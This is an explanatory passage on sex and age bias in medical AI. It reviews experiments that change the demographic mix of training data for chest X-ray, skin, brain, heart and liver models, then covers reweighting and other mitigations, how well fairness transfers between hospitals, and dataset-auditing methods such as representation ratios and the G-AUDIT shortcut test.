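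Doctors sometimes need to know a patient's age or sex to interpret a clinical sign. Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, trained models to detect severe thickening of the heart muscle from chest X-rays, without giving them age or sex. Of the five attributes tested, the final features contained the most information about age, followed by sex and then the thickness of the heart's walls. Pal and colleagues consider this clinically relevant because the diagnostic criteria depend on age and sex. The same wall thickness can count as severe in a woman but not in a man, so a model without information about sex would have to apply one limit to both. Because the study measured only what the features contain, it can't show whether the models use age and sex to interpret wall thickness correctly or to predict the diagnosis with little evidence from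 the heart itself.

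## What happens when the mix of patients in the training data is changed

When a model performs worse for women than for men, an obvious remedy is to train it on more women. To test this, researchers build several training sets from one archive, with the share of women ranging from 0 to 100%, usually in steps of 25 percentage points. They train a model on each set and test all the models on the same patients, evaluating men and women separately. They keep the sets the same size, because a model might otherwise improve simply from having more data. Each added woman therefore replaces a man, so the experiment measures any gain for one sex together with any loss for the other.

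### The original experiment on chest X-rays

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for later studies. The study used the ChestX-ray14 archive, which has labels for 14 diseases, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the images. Men and women had the same number of cases of each disease, so sex could not help predict the label.

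Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Models also performed significantly worse for a sex that made up 25% of the training set than they did when the set was balanced. But models trained on a balanced set were not significantly worse for either sex than models trained on that sex alone. The general pattern also held with two other types of network and with CheXpert.

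The most useful result for anyone assembling a dataset is that, in an archive of this size, one balanced dataset worked about as well for both sexes as two single-sex datasets would have. Reducing the share of women from 100% to 50% did not measurably worsen performance for women, but reducing it to 25% did.

### Skin, brain, heart and liver data

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with images of skin lesions from ISIC, a public archive. In every training set, half of the lesions were malignant, and each sex had equal numbers of patients above and below 60. The network did better for men when at least 75% of the patients were men. It did about equally well for both sexes in balanced sets and in sets with up to 95% women, and did better for women only when the training set contained no men. It seems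 that men needed only 5% of the training set, about 220 lesions, to get equally good results, while women needed more than 25%. This asymmetry may be partly chance, because the team ran only five repeats per mix and no significance tests.

They then tested the same models, without retraining, on two other image collections. On PAD-UFES-20, a set of 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil, performance dropped sharply and the sex mix of the training data mattered less. On DERM7PT, whose images, like ISIC's, were taken with a dermatoscope (a skin microscope), results for men and women stayed closer together whatever the training mix. These tests reused existing models, so they are not independent replications, but they suggest that part of the effect was specific to ISIC.

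For age, Raumanns and colleagues compared training sets of mostly young patients, mostly old patients and an even mix. With all three sets, the models performed best on patients up to 50 and generally worst on the oldest, so balancing the ages did not remove the gap. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the mostly old set had only half as many images as the mostly young one. Second, among patients up to 50, those with malignant lesions were mostly close to 50, while those with benign lesions were of all ages, so signs of age alone would help a model tell malignant from benign lesions in this group.

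Changing the sex ratio had a different effect with brain scans. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, trained two types of model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. One was a logistic regression that used age, the volume inside the skull and the volumes of two brain regions. The other was a neural network with 337,000 weights that received the whole scan. The share of women in the training data had no significant effect on the performance of the logistic regression, which was the more accurate model. The neural network tended to improve for both sexes as the share of women rose.

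That improvement was significant only on the harder task of recognising which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within five years. All the networks were tested on this task with the same 514 people, so the pattern may not hold for others. Age could also have affected the results. The women who had Alzheimer's or later developed it were almost four years younger on average than the men, so replacing men with women probably made the training patients younger too.

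Studies of heart and liver disease have used tables of test results from far fewer patients. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* covers random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on two public heart datasets. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, used the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, described earlier. Both studies balanced the sexes with SMOTE rather than keeping the training set at a fixed size. SMOTE takes two similar patients and creates an artificial one with values in between.

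| Study and data | Size | Mixes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larrazabal and colleagues, chest X-rays | 48,568 images per split | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% women | Each sex did worse at a share of 25% or less |
| Raumanns and colleagues, skin, by sex | About 4,400 images | 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 and 100% women | Men ahead up to 25% women, women ahead only at 100% |
| Raumanns and colleagues, skin, by age | 2,948 to 5,932 images | Mostly young, even, mostly old | Youngest best with every mix |
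| Petersen and colleagues, brain MRI | 379 scans | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% women | More women tended to help both sexes (network); no effect (logistic regression) |
| *Sex-Based Performance Disparities*, coronary artery disease | 522 patients, 715 after balancing | Original, balanced | Missed cases: women 25% → 5%, men 13% → 12% |
| *Sex-Based Performance Disparities*, deaths in heart failure | 209 patients, 272 after balancing | Original, balanced | Missed cases: women 36% → 85%, men 28% → 67% |
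| Straw and Wu, liver disease | 583 patients, 1,190 after balancing | Original, balanced | Extra share of cases missed in women: 24 → 29 points (logistic regression), 21 → 13 (random forest) |

The heart and liver results are weak evidence about the effect of balancing the data. In the balanced heart experiments, overall accuracy is exactly halfway between the figures for men and women, so the test set probably contained equal numbers of each. This suggests that the researchers created the artificial women before setting test patients aside. An artificial woman in the test set could then have values between those of two real women in the training set, which would make the model's task unfairly easy. That may explain much of the fall from 25% to 5%.

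In the liver data, balancing the sexes widened the gap in disease rates between women and men. Straw and Wu first added healthy patients until there were as many as sick ones, then added women until there were 595 of each sex. The share of patients with liver disease fell from 65% to 31% among women, but only from 73% to 54% among men. A model trained on the balanced data is more likely to miss disease in women, because most of the women in that data are healthy.

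### Why the results differ

The effect of changing the mix depends partly on how easily a model can distinguish the groups. Networks can recognise sex almost perfectly on chest X-rays, but a network that Raumanns and colleagues trained to predict both sex and malignancy from images of skin lesions reached an AUROC of only 0.73 for sex. If a model can hardly distinguish men's lesions from women's, most of what it learns from one sex will also apply to the other.

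The disease itself may also present differently in men and women. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* is about predicting liver cancer from the records of people with fatty liver disease. In this study, a model trained on men had an AUROC of 0.927 for men but 0.834 for women. Training on both sexes gave the best results.

Training on equal numbers of men and women can't remove such a difference. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports better results for women, although its training data contained equal numbers of both sexes, according to Raumanns and colleagues. *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* (Massoumzadeh, Tiemann Powles and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 brain imaging studies, and 108 (90%) found a sex difference in at least one variable. That percentage probably overstates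 how often the sexes differ, because the review included only studies that analysed sex, and many of them measured several variables.

Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may have worse symptoms than men with the same amount of brain damage, so doctors diagnose them at an earlier stage. Scans of early disease might be especially useful for training a network. But early disease should also be harder to detect, so earlier diagnosis doesn't easily explain why their models generally did better for women.

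Total size matters because even a small share of a large dataset can be enough to train on. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Sies and colleagues of a commercial skin cancer network. The network's training data contained more men than women, but its performance did not differ significantly between the sexes. It was trained on more than 150,000 images, and 5% of those would be more than 7,500 images, which is larger than any training set in the 2026 experiment. Size could also explain why training only on one sex gave the best results for that sex in the small skin datasets, while balanced training worked equally well in the large X-ray archive.

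How common the disease is in each group matters separately from the group's size. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, a study of an imaging method that combines light and ultrasound, varied the training data from the disease being equally common in men and women to every sick patient being male. It concluded that shortcut learning made the models biased by sex. This could happen even in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women.

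Balancing the data also doesn't correct biased labels. If doctors have missed the disease in many women, adding more women's records gives the model more wrong labels to learn from.

### Reweighting

Ordinary training minimises the total error over all patients, so a group that makes up 80% of the data has far more influence than one that makes up 20%. Reweighting multiplies each patient's error by a weight that depends on the group:

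w = N / (G × n)

Here N is the number of patients in the training set, G is the number of groups, and n is the number of patients in this patient's group. Each group then has the same total weight.

Suppose 1,000 patients report the same symptom, and the symptom is a sign of heart disease more often in women than in men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| With heart disease | 80 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
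| Weight | 1,000 / (2 × 800) = 0.625 | 1,000 / (2 × 200) = 2.5 |
| Weighted patients | 500 | 500 |
| Weighted patients with heart disease | 50 | 200 |

A model whose only input is the symptom gives everyone the same risk. Without weights it predicts 16% (160 of 1,000), and with weights 25% (250 of 1,000). If the hospital flags patients with a predicted risk above 20%, it flags nobody with the unweighted model and misses all 160 cases. With the weighted model it flags everybody, including the 80 sick women and 80 sick men, but it also sends 720 healthy men and 120 healthy women for further tests.

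The weighted model predicts a risk of 25% instead of 16%, which is closer to the true risk for women (40%) but further from the true risk for men (10%). Its average prediction is also too high for the 1,000 patients overall. If the model could distinguish men from women, it would predict 10% for men and 40% for women with or without the weights. Reweighting therefore has the most effect when one model can't fit both groups well.

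As with the UK Biobank weights, this weighting reduces precision. The data still include only 200 women, and an average estimated from these 1,000 weighted patients is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted patients.

Developers can also choose weights to remove an association between group and label. For each combination of group and label, the weight is

(patients in the group × patients with the label) / (N × patients with both).

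In the original liver data, these weights would range from 0.81 for healthy women to 1.10 for women with liver disease. They would make the disease equally common in both sexes, at 71%, without adding artificial patients. But they also hide any real difference between the sexes in how common the disease is.

### Other remedies during training

**Oversampling** repeats patients from a small group instead of weighting them. If every woman in the example appeared four times, the result would be nearly the same as with the weights. But a flexible model may memorise the repeated patients. SMOTE avoids exact copies, but it still makes its artificial patients from the same few real ones.

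**Matching on age** removes patients until the groups have the same mix of ages. In the earlier example of age and insurance, matching would keep 200 old and 200 young patients from each insurance group. The rate of disease would then be 20% in both groups, but matching would discard 1,200 of the 2,000 patients, including three-quarters of the old people with public insurance. Developers can instead match patients with the disease to patients without it by age. Brown and colleagues did this in their effusion experiment, and performance then varied little with age. But a model trained this way does not learn that the disease becomes more common with age, so its scores need adjusting before anyone reads them as risks.

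**Worst-group training** changes the weights as the model learns:

1. Calculate the average error in each group.
2. Increase the weight of the groups with the largest errors.
3. Update the model using the new weights, and repeat.

The aim is to minimize the error in the group where the model performs worst. Unlike ordinary reweighting, this method can help a large group on which the model performs poorly. It can go wrong if a group's error is high because its labels are unreliable, since it will keep giving those labels more weight.

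*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on MIMIC-CXR. With ordinary training, the model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Resampling narrowed such gaps in some cases. Adversarial training, which penalises a network if its features reveal the patient's group, and worst-group training could both close this age gap with a similar overall AUROC.

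Among models that predicted "no finding", those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration and, on average, lower precision. The correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. Yang and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to be equal can make performance worse for every group.

In the heart datasets, an adversarial method reduced the difference in missed cases between men and women from 28 to 19 percentage points for coronary artery disease, but overall accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.9%. For heart failure, the difference fell only from 21 to 20 points. In the skin experiments, adversarial training did not remove the advantage for men when most of the training patients were men.

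**Separate models** for men and women avoid a compromise between the two, but each model has less data. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2026) describes models trained on 127 men and 185 women to detect fatty liver disease. The best separate models had AUROCs of 0.793 for men and 0.681 for women, compared with 0.769 for a model trained on everyone. The paper concludes that separate training helped men but remained inadequate for women. But the test set had only 79 women, so the AUROC for women has a margin of error of about 0.12. The 0.769 also covers both sexes together, so it isn't a fair comparison for either. A hospital that uses separate models has to choose one for each patient from the recorded sex, so an error in that field would lead it to use the wrong model.

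**Synthetic patients** created by a generative model can be more varied than those from SMOTE. According to Raumanns and colleagues, Ktena and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic images made models fairer for tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin photographs. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, gives an example in which synthetic images raised a model's AUROC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933, but this overall figure doesn't show which patients benefited. A generator trained on few images of old women may produce unrealistic ones, or reproduce any shortcut in the original images.

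### Whether the gain survives at another hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using different methods and settings, and tested them on five other archives. Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but equality between groups carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic examined, models with smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the correlation between gaps on MIMIC-CXR and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. It was highest for effusion and age, at 0.98.

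At Stanford, one model that they trained on CheXpert wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. When they tested it on MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. The new gap is the old gap plus the difference between the two increases, so a developer who removes the gap at the first hospital controls only part of the gap at the second.

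The way a label is applied may also differ between datasets. In the data that Yang and colleagues used, 10% of CheXpert images had the label "no finding", compared with 40% in MIMIC-CXR. Differences between patients could explain some of this gap, but the label probably isn't applied in the same way in both archives. If so, a correction fitted to one hospital's labels may be wrong for another's.

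A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the next hospital. Across 42 combinations of archive, diagnosis and characteristic, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data. Adversarial training gave the smallest average gap of the methods tested. The paper reports P values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but they greatly overstate the certainty because the tests compared 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 results.

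Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, report a more encouraging transfer from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. They kept most of a trained network frozen and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. This required fitting about 20,000 numbers instead of 8 million. They also used active learning, starting with 15,000 labelled images and, in each of ten rounds, adding the 2,000 whose predictions were least certain. The combination reduced the gaps between sexes and between age groups in both archives more than the other methods they tried.

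Their measure makes the result for age hard to interpret. They compared groups by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common a disease is. A model that ranks patients at random scores roughly the share of patients who have the disease. In their CheXpert data, the four diseases were on average about 6 percentage points more common in the older group, so random ranking would produce a gap of about 6 points, which is larger than the 4.1-point gap they set out to reduce.

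## Auditing who and what is in a dataset

Before training a model, a developer can check a dataset for many of the problems described so far. The developer first checks what each column means, then who the patients are and how many have the disease, and finally whether any columns could act as shortcuts. Only the search for shortcuts requires machine learning, and the other checks can be done with a spreadsheet and some statistics from outside the dataset.

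### Tracing each field to its source

For each column, an auditor needs to know who entered the values, which options they could choose from and what later users changed. Finding this out is hardest when a dataset combines several sources, because someone has to decide which columns count as the same variable. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) lists the columns used for five such variables in three American datasets, and the table shows four of the five.

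| Shared variable | Diabetes 130-US Hospitals (hospital records) | NHANES (health survey) | CMS SynPUF (artificial Medicare claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | "Gender" column | Gender item | Sex code |
| Age group | Age band | Age in years | Date of birth |
| Income | Insurer and source of admission | Family income, also relative to the poverty line | Eligibility for Medicaid or a subsidy, otherwise the state |
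| Earlier visits | Inpatient, outpatient and emergency visits | Questions on use of health care | Earlier claims |

Only the survey records anyone's income. The hospital column combines an insurer with how the patient arrived, so anyone who merged the three would be comparing different things under one name. The row for earlier visits has a similar problem, because the NHANES questions it lists cover whether a person has a usual place for care and what kind of place it is, and can't give a number of visits.

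Summary statistics can also expose a misread field. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026) reports a mean age of 56 in 77,104 notes from MIMIC-III, with a standard deviation of 41 years. In notes from another health system, the standard deviation was about 16. The difference is probably because MIMIC-III gives patients over 89 an age of 300. If 2.4% of the notes had that age and the rest averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 16, the overall mean and standard deviation would almost exactly match the reported ones.

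The auditor should also record how many patients remain after each processing step. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An give the size of their diabetes test set as 20,203 in most places and 20,354 in one. A reader can't tell whether the second number is a mistake or the size of a different set of records.

### Choosing a comparison population

A representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of a comparison population. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, and a ratio of 0.5 means the group's share of the dataset is half its share of the population. The ratio depends heavily on the comparison population.

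Suppose a dataset of 10,000 patients includes 600 people under 40 and 600 cases of the disease, 30 of them in people under 40. The comparison shares in the table are also invented.

| Comparison population | Share under 40 in the dataset | Share under 40 in the comparison population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the area | 6% of all patients | 50% | 0.12 |
| People diagnosed with the disease | 5% of cases | 5% | 1.0 |
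| Patients on whom doctors will use the model | 6% of all patients | 15% | 0.4 |

Young people are badly under-represented compared with their share of residents, but that may only mean that they seldom need this kind of care. Compared with their share of people who have the disease, they are perfectly represented. The third row usually matters most to a developer, because it describes the patients for whom the model will make predictions. If 15% of those patients are under 40, a developer who relied on the second row would have missed the shortage of young people in the dataset.

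Demographic figures are often hardest to find for the patients a model is intended to serve. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that detecting bias in a test set as a whole requires a good estimate of the target population. A hospital that plans to use a model on chest X-rays could count the patients it X-rayed last year, but a company that hopes to sell to hundreds of hospitals can only guess at the mix of patients.

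The comparison with diagnosed people has a more basic weakness because undertesting affects both sides of it. If 50 of every 1,000 diagnosed patients are under 40, and doctors miss half of the cases in that age group but none in older people, another 50 people under 40 have the disease without knowing it. The true share of under-40s is then 100 of 1,050, or 9.5%, rather than 5%, and the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.53. National disease statistics can make a dataset look representative because they omit the same patients.

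Comparisons with residents avoid this problem because a census doesn't depend on diagnosis. They help show who never reaches the hospital, but are a poor standard for the training data itself.

### Ratios, standardised differences and distances

Clinical trial researchers often consider a group adequately represented if its share of participants divided by its share of people with the disease is between 0.8 and 1.2. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, call this range "somewhat ad hoc". The highest possible ratio also depends on the group's size. It is 1.67 for a group that makes up 60% of the population and 100 for a group that makes up 1%.

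The standardised difference expresses a gap in standard deviations. For two shares p₁ and p₂, it is

(p₁ − p₂) / √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2].

In the example, the standardised difference is −0.30 for intended patients and −1.12 for residents. The same approach works for average age, with the difference in means in the numerator and the usual standard deviations in the denominator. Epidemiologists often treat a standardised difference within 0.1 of zero as negligible, but this rule is too lenient for rare groups. If a group makes up 2% of intended patients but 1% of the dataset, half of its expected members are missing, yet the standardised difference is only −0.08. An auditor who reports both measures will catch this shortfall.

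Whitney and colleagues wanted one number for a whole variable, such as all the age bands together, and used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If S is the mix of patients in the dataset, T the mix in the comparison population and M the average of the two, the distance is

√[½ D(S‖M) + ½ D(T‖M)], where D(S‖M) = Σ S(x) log₂(S(x) / M(x)).

The sum runs over the categories x. A distance of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no category in common. With two age groups, the dataset in the example is 0.13 from the intended patients and 0.44 from the residents. Swapping the two mixes doesn't change the distance, so it would also be 0.13 if the dataset had 15% young people and the intended patients 6%. The distance is good for tracking a dataset over time, but you still need the ratios to see who is missing.

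Their method also needs care with empty categories. According to the paper, the sum includes only categories that contain someone in both populations, which, taken literally, would hide the complete absence of a group. For example, children make up 22% of Americans, so with two categories, children and adults, the distance between an adults-only dataset and the US population is 0.35. Leaving out the empty category reduces it to 0.10.

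The team applied the distance to the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American archive set up for COVID-19 research, which by August 2022 had scans from more than 40,000 patients at six sites. They compared all the archive's patients to the 2020 census, and its COVID-19 patients to national case counts. The two comparisons gave similar results for age. For sex, the archive as a whole resembled the census more closely than its COVID-19 patients resembled the national cases, and this difference grew slightly as the proportion of men rose.

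Neither population is ideal for judging a model that reads scans. National case counts include many people with mild COVID-19 who would never need a scan, whereas the archive contains people whom doctors scanned. Men were more likely than women to be admitted with COVID-19, so a higher share of men in the archive could match the patients a model will see.

The reference data had gaps too, with no ethnicity recorded for more than 40% of the national COVID-19 cases. Whitney and colleagues think this explains much of the distance for that variable. If "not reported" counts as a category, complete records make an archive look unrepresentative.

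Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An therefore check whether the comparison population differs from the dataset in geography, period or coverage before using it. If it does, they mix the outside figures with the dataset's own. They then weight each patient by the group's target share divided by its observed share, which is 1 divided by the representation ratio. Young patients with a ratio of 0.4 would get a weight of 2.5. If the auditor first averaged the 15% target with the observed 6%, the weight would be only 1.75, so mixing leaves part of the shortage uncorrected. Their procedure also caps the largest weights, which belong to the most underrepresented groups.

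### Crossing the variables

A dataset can match its comparison population on each variable separately and still be badly unbalanced. In the following example, half of the patients are women and half are over 65.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| 65 or under | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Comparing men with women in this dataset mostly means comparing old people with younger ones, and separate tables for sex and age would not reveal this.

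An auditor should also cross-tabulate patient characteristics with technical ones. Under the pathology recommendations, some associations are acceptable, such as diagnoses varying with age, but the choice of slide scanner should not vary with age. If one hospital has older patients and a newer scanner, a model can learn to treat the look of that scanner's images as a sign of age or of diseases associated with it.

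The archive an image came from can have the same effect. Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier to tell which of four public chest X-ray archives an image belonged to, and it was almost always right. PadChest patients are generally much older than ChestX-ray14 patients, so a model trained on both archives could easily use an image's source, rather than anatomy, to estimate age. Cross-tabulating archive with age, sex and label would show how much a model could gain from recognizing the archive.

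An audit can't cross every variable with every other. Two sexes, four age bands, five levels of deprivation and two kinds of residence make 80 combinations. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, that is an average of 125 per combination, and many combinations will have far fewer. Auditors have to choose which variables to cross, and they need a reason for each choice. They might cross age and sex for a disease that changes with menopause, or deprivation and residence where travel affects diagnosis.

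### Comparing missing values

The next check is the share of missing values in each column, broken down by group and by label, because overall figures can hide the pattern. If a blood test is missing for 10% of patients, a laboratory fault may have affected everyone equally, or doctors may rarely order the test for young women.

The auditor first has to distinguish missing values from real zeros. A person with no recorded visits may have been well, or may have gone to a hospital outside the dataset. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An mark information that a source doesn't collect instead of entering zero. They also flag records in which at least 25% of the values are missing or the number of earlier visits is in the top 1%. These rules flagged 203 of the 20,203 records in their diabetes test set. It would be sensible to count such flags by age and income before acting on them, because frequent visits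 are often a sign of chronic illness rather than a faulty record.

Deleting incomplete records selects patients by whether their details were recorded. A widely available subset of the MIDRC archive included only X-rays for which age, sex and race were available, according to RSNA's *MIDRC Chest Radiographs for COVID (Lin 2024 subset)*. This rule allows comparisons between groups, but those comparisons leave out patients missing any of these details. An auditor can check the effect by comparing the kept and deleted records on fields that both have, such as label, hospital and machine type.

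Adding a "missing" flag as a model input allows incomplete records to be kept, but it also lets the model base predictions on whether a value is missing. This may help at a hospital that orders a test only when doctors suspect illness, but mislead the model at one that orders it for everyone.

### Counting the cases in each group

A group can have plenty of patients but too few with the disease. In the dataset of 10,000, 6% of the patients are under 40, 40% of those are women, and 5% of these women have the disease:

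10,000 × 0.06 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 12 cases.

Suppose someone tests a model on all of them and its sensitivity appears to be 0.80. The approximate 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which gives

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 12) ≈ 0.23.

The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1, so the result is compatible with a model that misses two in five of these women and with one that misses none. The formula is only a rough guide with 12 cases, since it gives an upper limit above 1. A sensitivity of exactly 0.80 isn't possible, because finding nine of the 12 gives 0.75 and finding ten gives 0.83.

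The calculation is also optimistic because it uses every case for testing. If the developer keeps 80% of the data for training, the test set will have two or three young women with the disease. If a quarter of the 12 lack a blood test that the model requires, nine remain in the whole dataset and the margin rises to 0.26.

| Margin of error wanted | Cases needed | Women under 40 needed | Total patients needed at the same proportions |
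|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 12 | 240 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 62 | 1,240 | About 52,000 |
| 0.05 | 246 | 4,920 | 205,000 |

A test set can have many positive cases overall but too few in a small group to measure sensitivity reliably. The diabetes test set had 2,254 hospital stays that were followed by a readmission within 30 days. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An divided the lowest sensitivity in any racial group by the highest and got 0.44, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.69. They warn that such ratios are unstable when a small group has few positive cases.

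Proportional representation and adequate numbers are therefore different aims. If women under 40 make up 2.4% of the intended patients, the example dataset has a representation ratio of 1 for them but contains only 12 cases. Proportional data can give an accurate estimate of how often a model will be right across all patients. To measure how well it works for a small group, a developer usually has to collect more cases from that group than its share of the patients.

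Suppose the developer adds 4,680 women under 40, which brings the number of cases to 246. Women under 40 now make up a third of the dataset and have a representation ratio of 14. The developer can restore the original proportions for results about all patients by giving each of these women a weight of 0.07 and everyone else a weight of 1.47. The weights aren't needed for results about young women.

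Adding only young women who have the disease would be cheaper, and it would be enough to measure sensitivity. But nearly all the young women in the dataset would then be sick, and a model trained on it would learn to predict very high risk for young women. Such an enriched sample is safer in a test set than in a training set.

### What G-AUDIT measures

The checks so far show who is in the data and which characteristics go together. G-AUDIT also tests whether a model could infer a characteristic from its input. Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released it in 2025, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports its publication in npj Digital Medicine.

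The method gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or measurements it receives. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores highly on both, because a model can't use an attribute it can't detect, and using one unrelated to the label wouldn't improve its predictions.

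Utility is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once the attribute is known. In the worked example at the start, 20% of the 2,000 patients had the disease (30% of the old and 10% of the young). Knowing age reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.722 bits to 0.675, so age has a utility of 0.047 bits. Unlike a correlation, mutual information also picks up relationships that change direction, such as a disease that mostly affects children and old people.

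G-AUDIT adjusts this figure for chance, because an attribute with many categories will appear informative by accident, and scales it so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

Utility measures one attribute at a time. In the same example, insurance has a utility of 0.016 bits, even though it adds no information about the disease once age is known. An auditor who sees insurance in the ranking still has to analyze it together with age to find out where the association comes from.

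### Predicting the attribute

Detectability is the mutual information between the recorded value of an attribute, such as age, and the value predicted by a network. Measuring it requires some training, but the network is trained to predict the attribute rather than the disease. As in the confident learning method described earlier, the auditor splits the dataset into parts and predicts the attribute for each part with a network trained on the others.

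All images of one patient should go into the same part, because a network might otherwise recognise the patient. Unlike the probes described earlier, this test doesn't require a finished diagnostic model.

A network may infer the attribute from the disease. In the worked example, 75% of patients with the disease are old, compared with 44% of those without it. A network that could detect only the disease would predict old for the sick and young for the healthy, and would be right for 60% of patients instead of 50%. Age would then seem detectable even though the input showed no sign of ageing.

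G-AUDIT's method therefore depends on whether the disease produces the input. If it does, as when a cancer changes the look of the skin, the auditor trains one network on patients with the label and another on patients without it. Everyone in each set has the same label, so recognising the disease no longer helps.

If the input comes first and leads to the label, the auditor must not split the data by label. For example, injury and infection can both lead to death in intensive care, so among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, even if the two are unrelated among patients as a whole. Death is a collider, like hospital admission in the earlier examples, and holding it constant would make an attribute seem detectable when it isn't.

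The paper describes how splitting by label can overstate detectability if the auditor pools the predictions afterwards. A network that has learned nothing will predict the most common age group for each label, which in the example is "old" for the sick and "young" for the healthy. The pooled predictions then correspond exactly to the label and carry 0.047 bits of information about age. This spurious information never exceeds the attribute's utility, and calculating detectability separately for each label removes it.

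### Estimating the worst case

A utility of 0.05 means little to a doctor. Drenkow and colleagues therefore offer an optional calibration, which translates utility into a possible loss of AUROC:

1. Insert an artificial mark that a model can't miss, such as a watermark on an image, an extra word in a note or an extra column in a table.
2. Make the mark agree with the label for every patient, then reverse it for a random share of patients to reduce its utility. Create several versions with different shares.
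3. Train a model on each version to predict the label.
4. Test each model on data in which the mark agrees with the label as often as in training, and on data in which it always indicates the opposite.
5. Find the fall in AUROC between the two tests at the utility of the real attribute.

In a dataset where half of the patients have the disease, a yes-or-no mark with a utility of 0.05 matches the label for about 63% of patients, but in the second test it matches for none. Few real changes between hospitals are this extreme, and real attributes are rarely as easy to see as a watermark. The result is therefore an approximate upper limit on the damage and would be too pessimistic as a forecast.

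*Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the method, provides some evidence that the two scores predict real harm. Attributes with higher utility were associated with larger falls in AUROC. Among attributes of equal utility, those that were easier to detect did more damage, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. The detectability test correctly identified 32 of 36 visible combinations.

### Skin images, intensive care and clinical notes

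The 2025 version applies G-AUDIT to three kinds of data. The skin images come from ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 photographs. The team sorted them into malignant and benign and left out any with a missing attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
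| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size are the most likely shortcuts. Each is slightly more informative about malignancy than age and far easier to detect, although the team had resized all the images before the audit. The worst-case loss in AUROC at these utilities was about 0.2. One score isn't enough, because a model could detect skin colour fairly well, for example, but using it would not improve the model's predictions.

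Age has about two-thirds of the utility of the year but a much lower detectability. The detectability score may understate the risk, because age was divided into 18 five-year bands and a network has to estimate age fairly precisely to score well. To use age as a shortcut for predicting malignancy, a model would only need to detect that a patient was old.

The team also scored the attribute predictions with F1, which was 0.74 for sex and 0.51 for image width. Because sex has two categories and width has many, a moderate score for width can represent much more information. Mutual information accounts for this difference in the number of categories.

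The second dataset, drawn from MIMIC-III, had 34,386 patient records. The label was death, and the inputs included measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The 40 audited attributes covered ethnicity, insurance, treatments and whether particular measurements were missing. Many of the most detectable attributes were those marking a missing measurement. A missing temperature, for example, was easy to detect because the table had a negative number in its place. Ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, such as vasopressin and noradrenaline, were also highly detectable. For some attributes, the worst-case loss of AUROC was again as high as 0.2.

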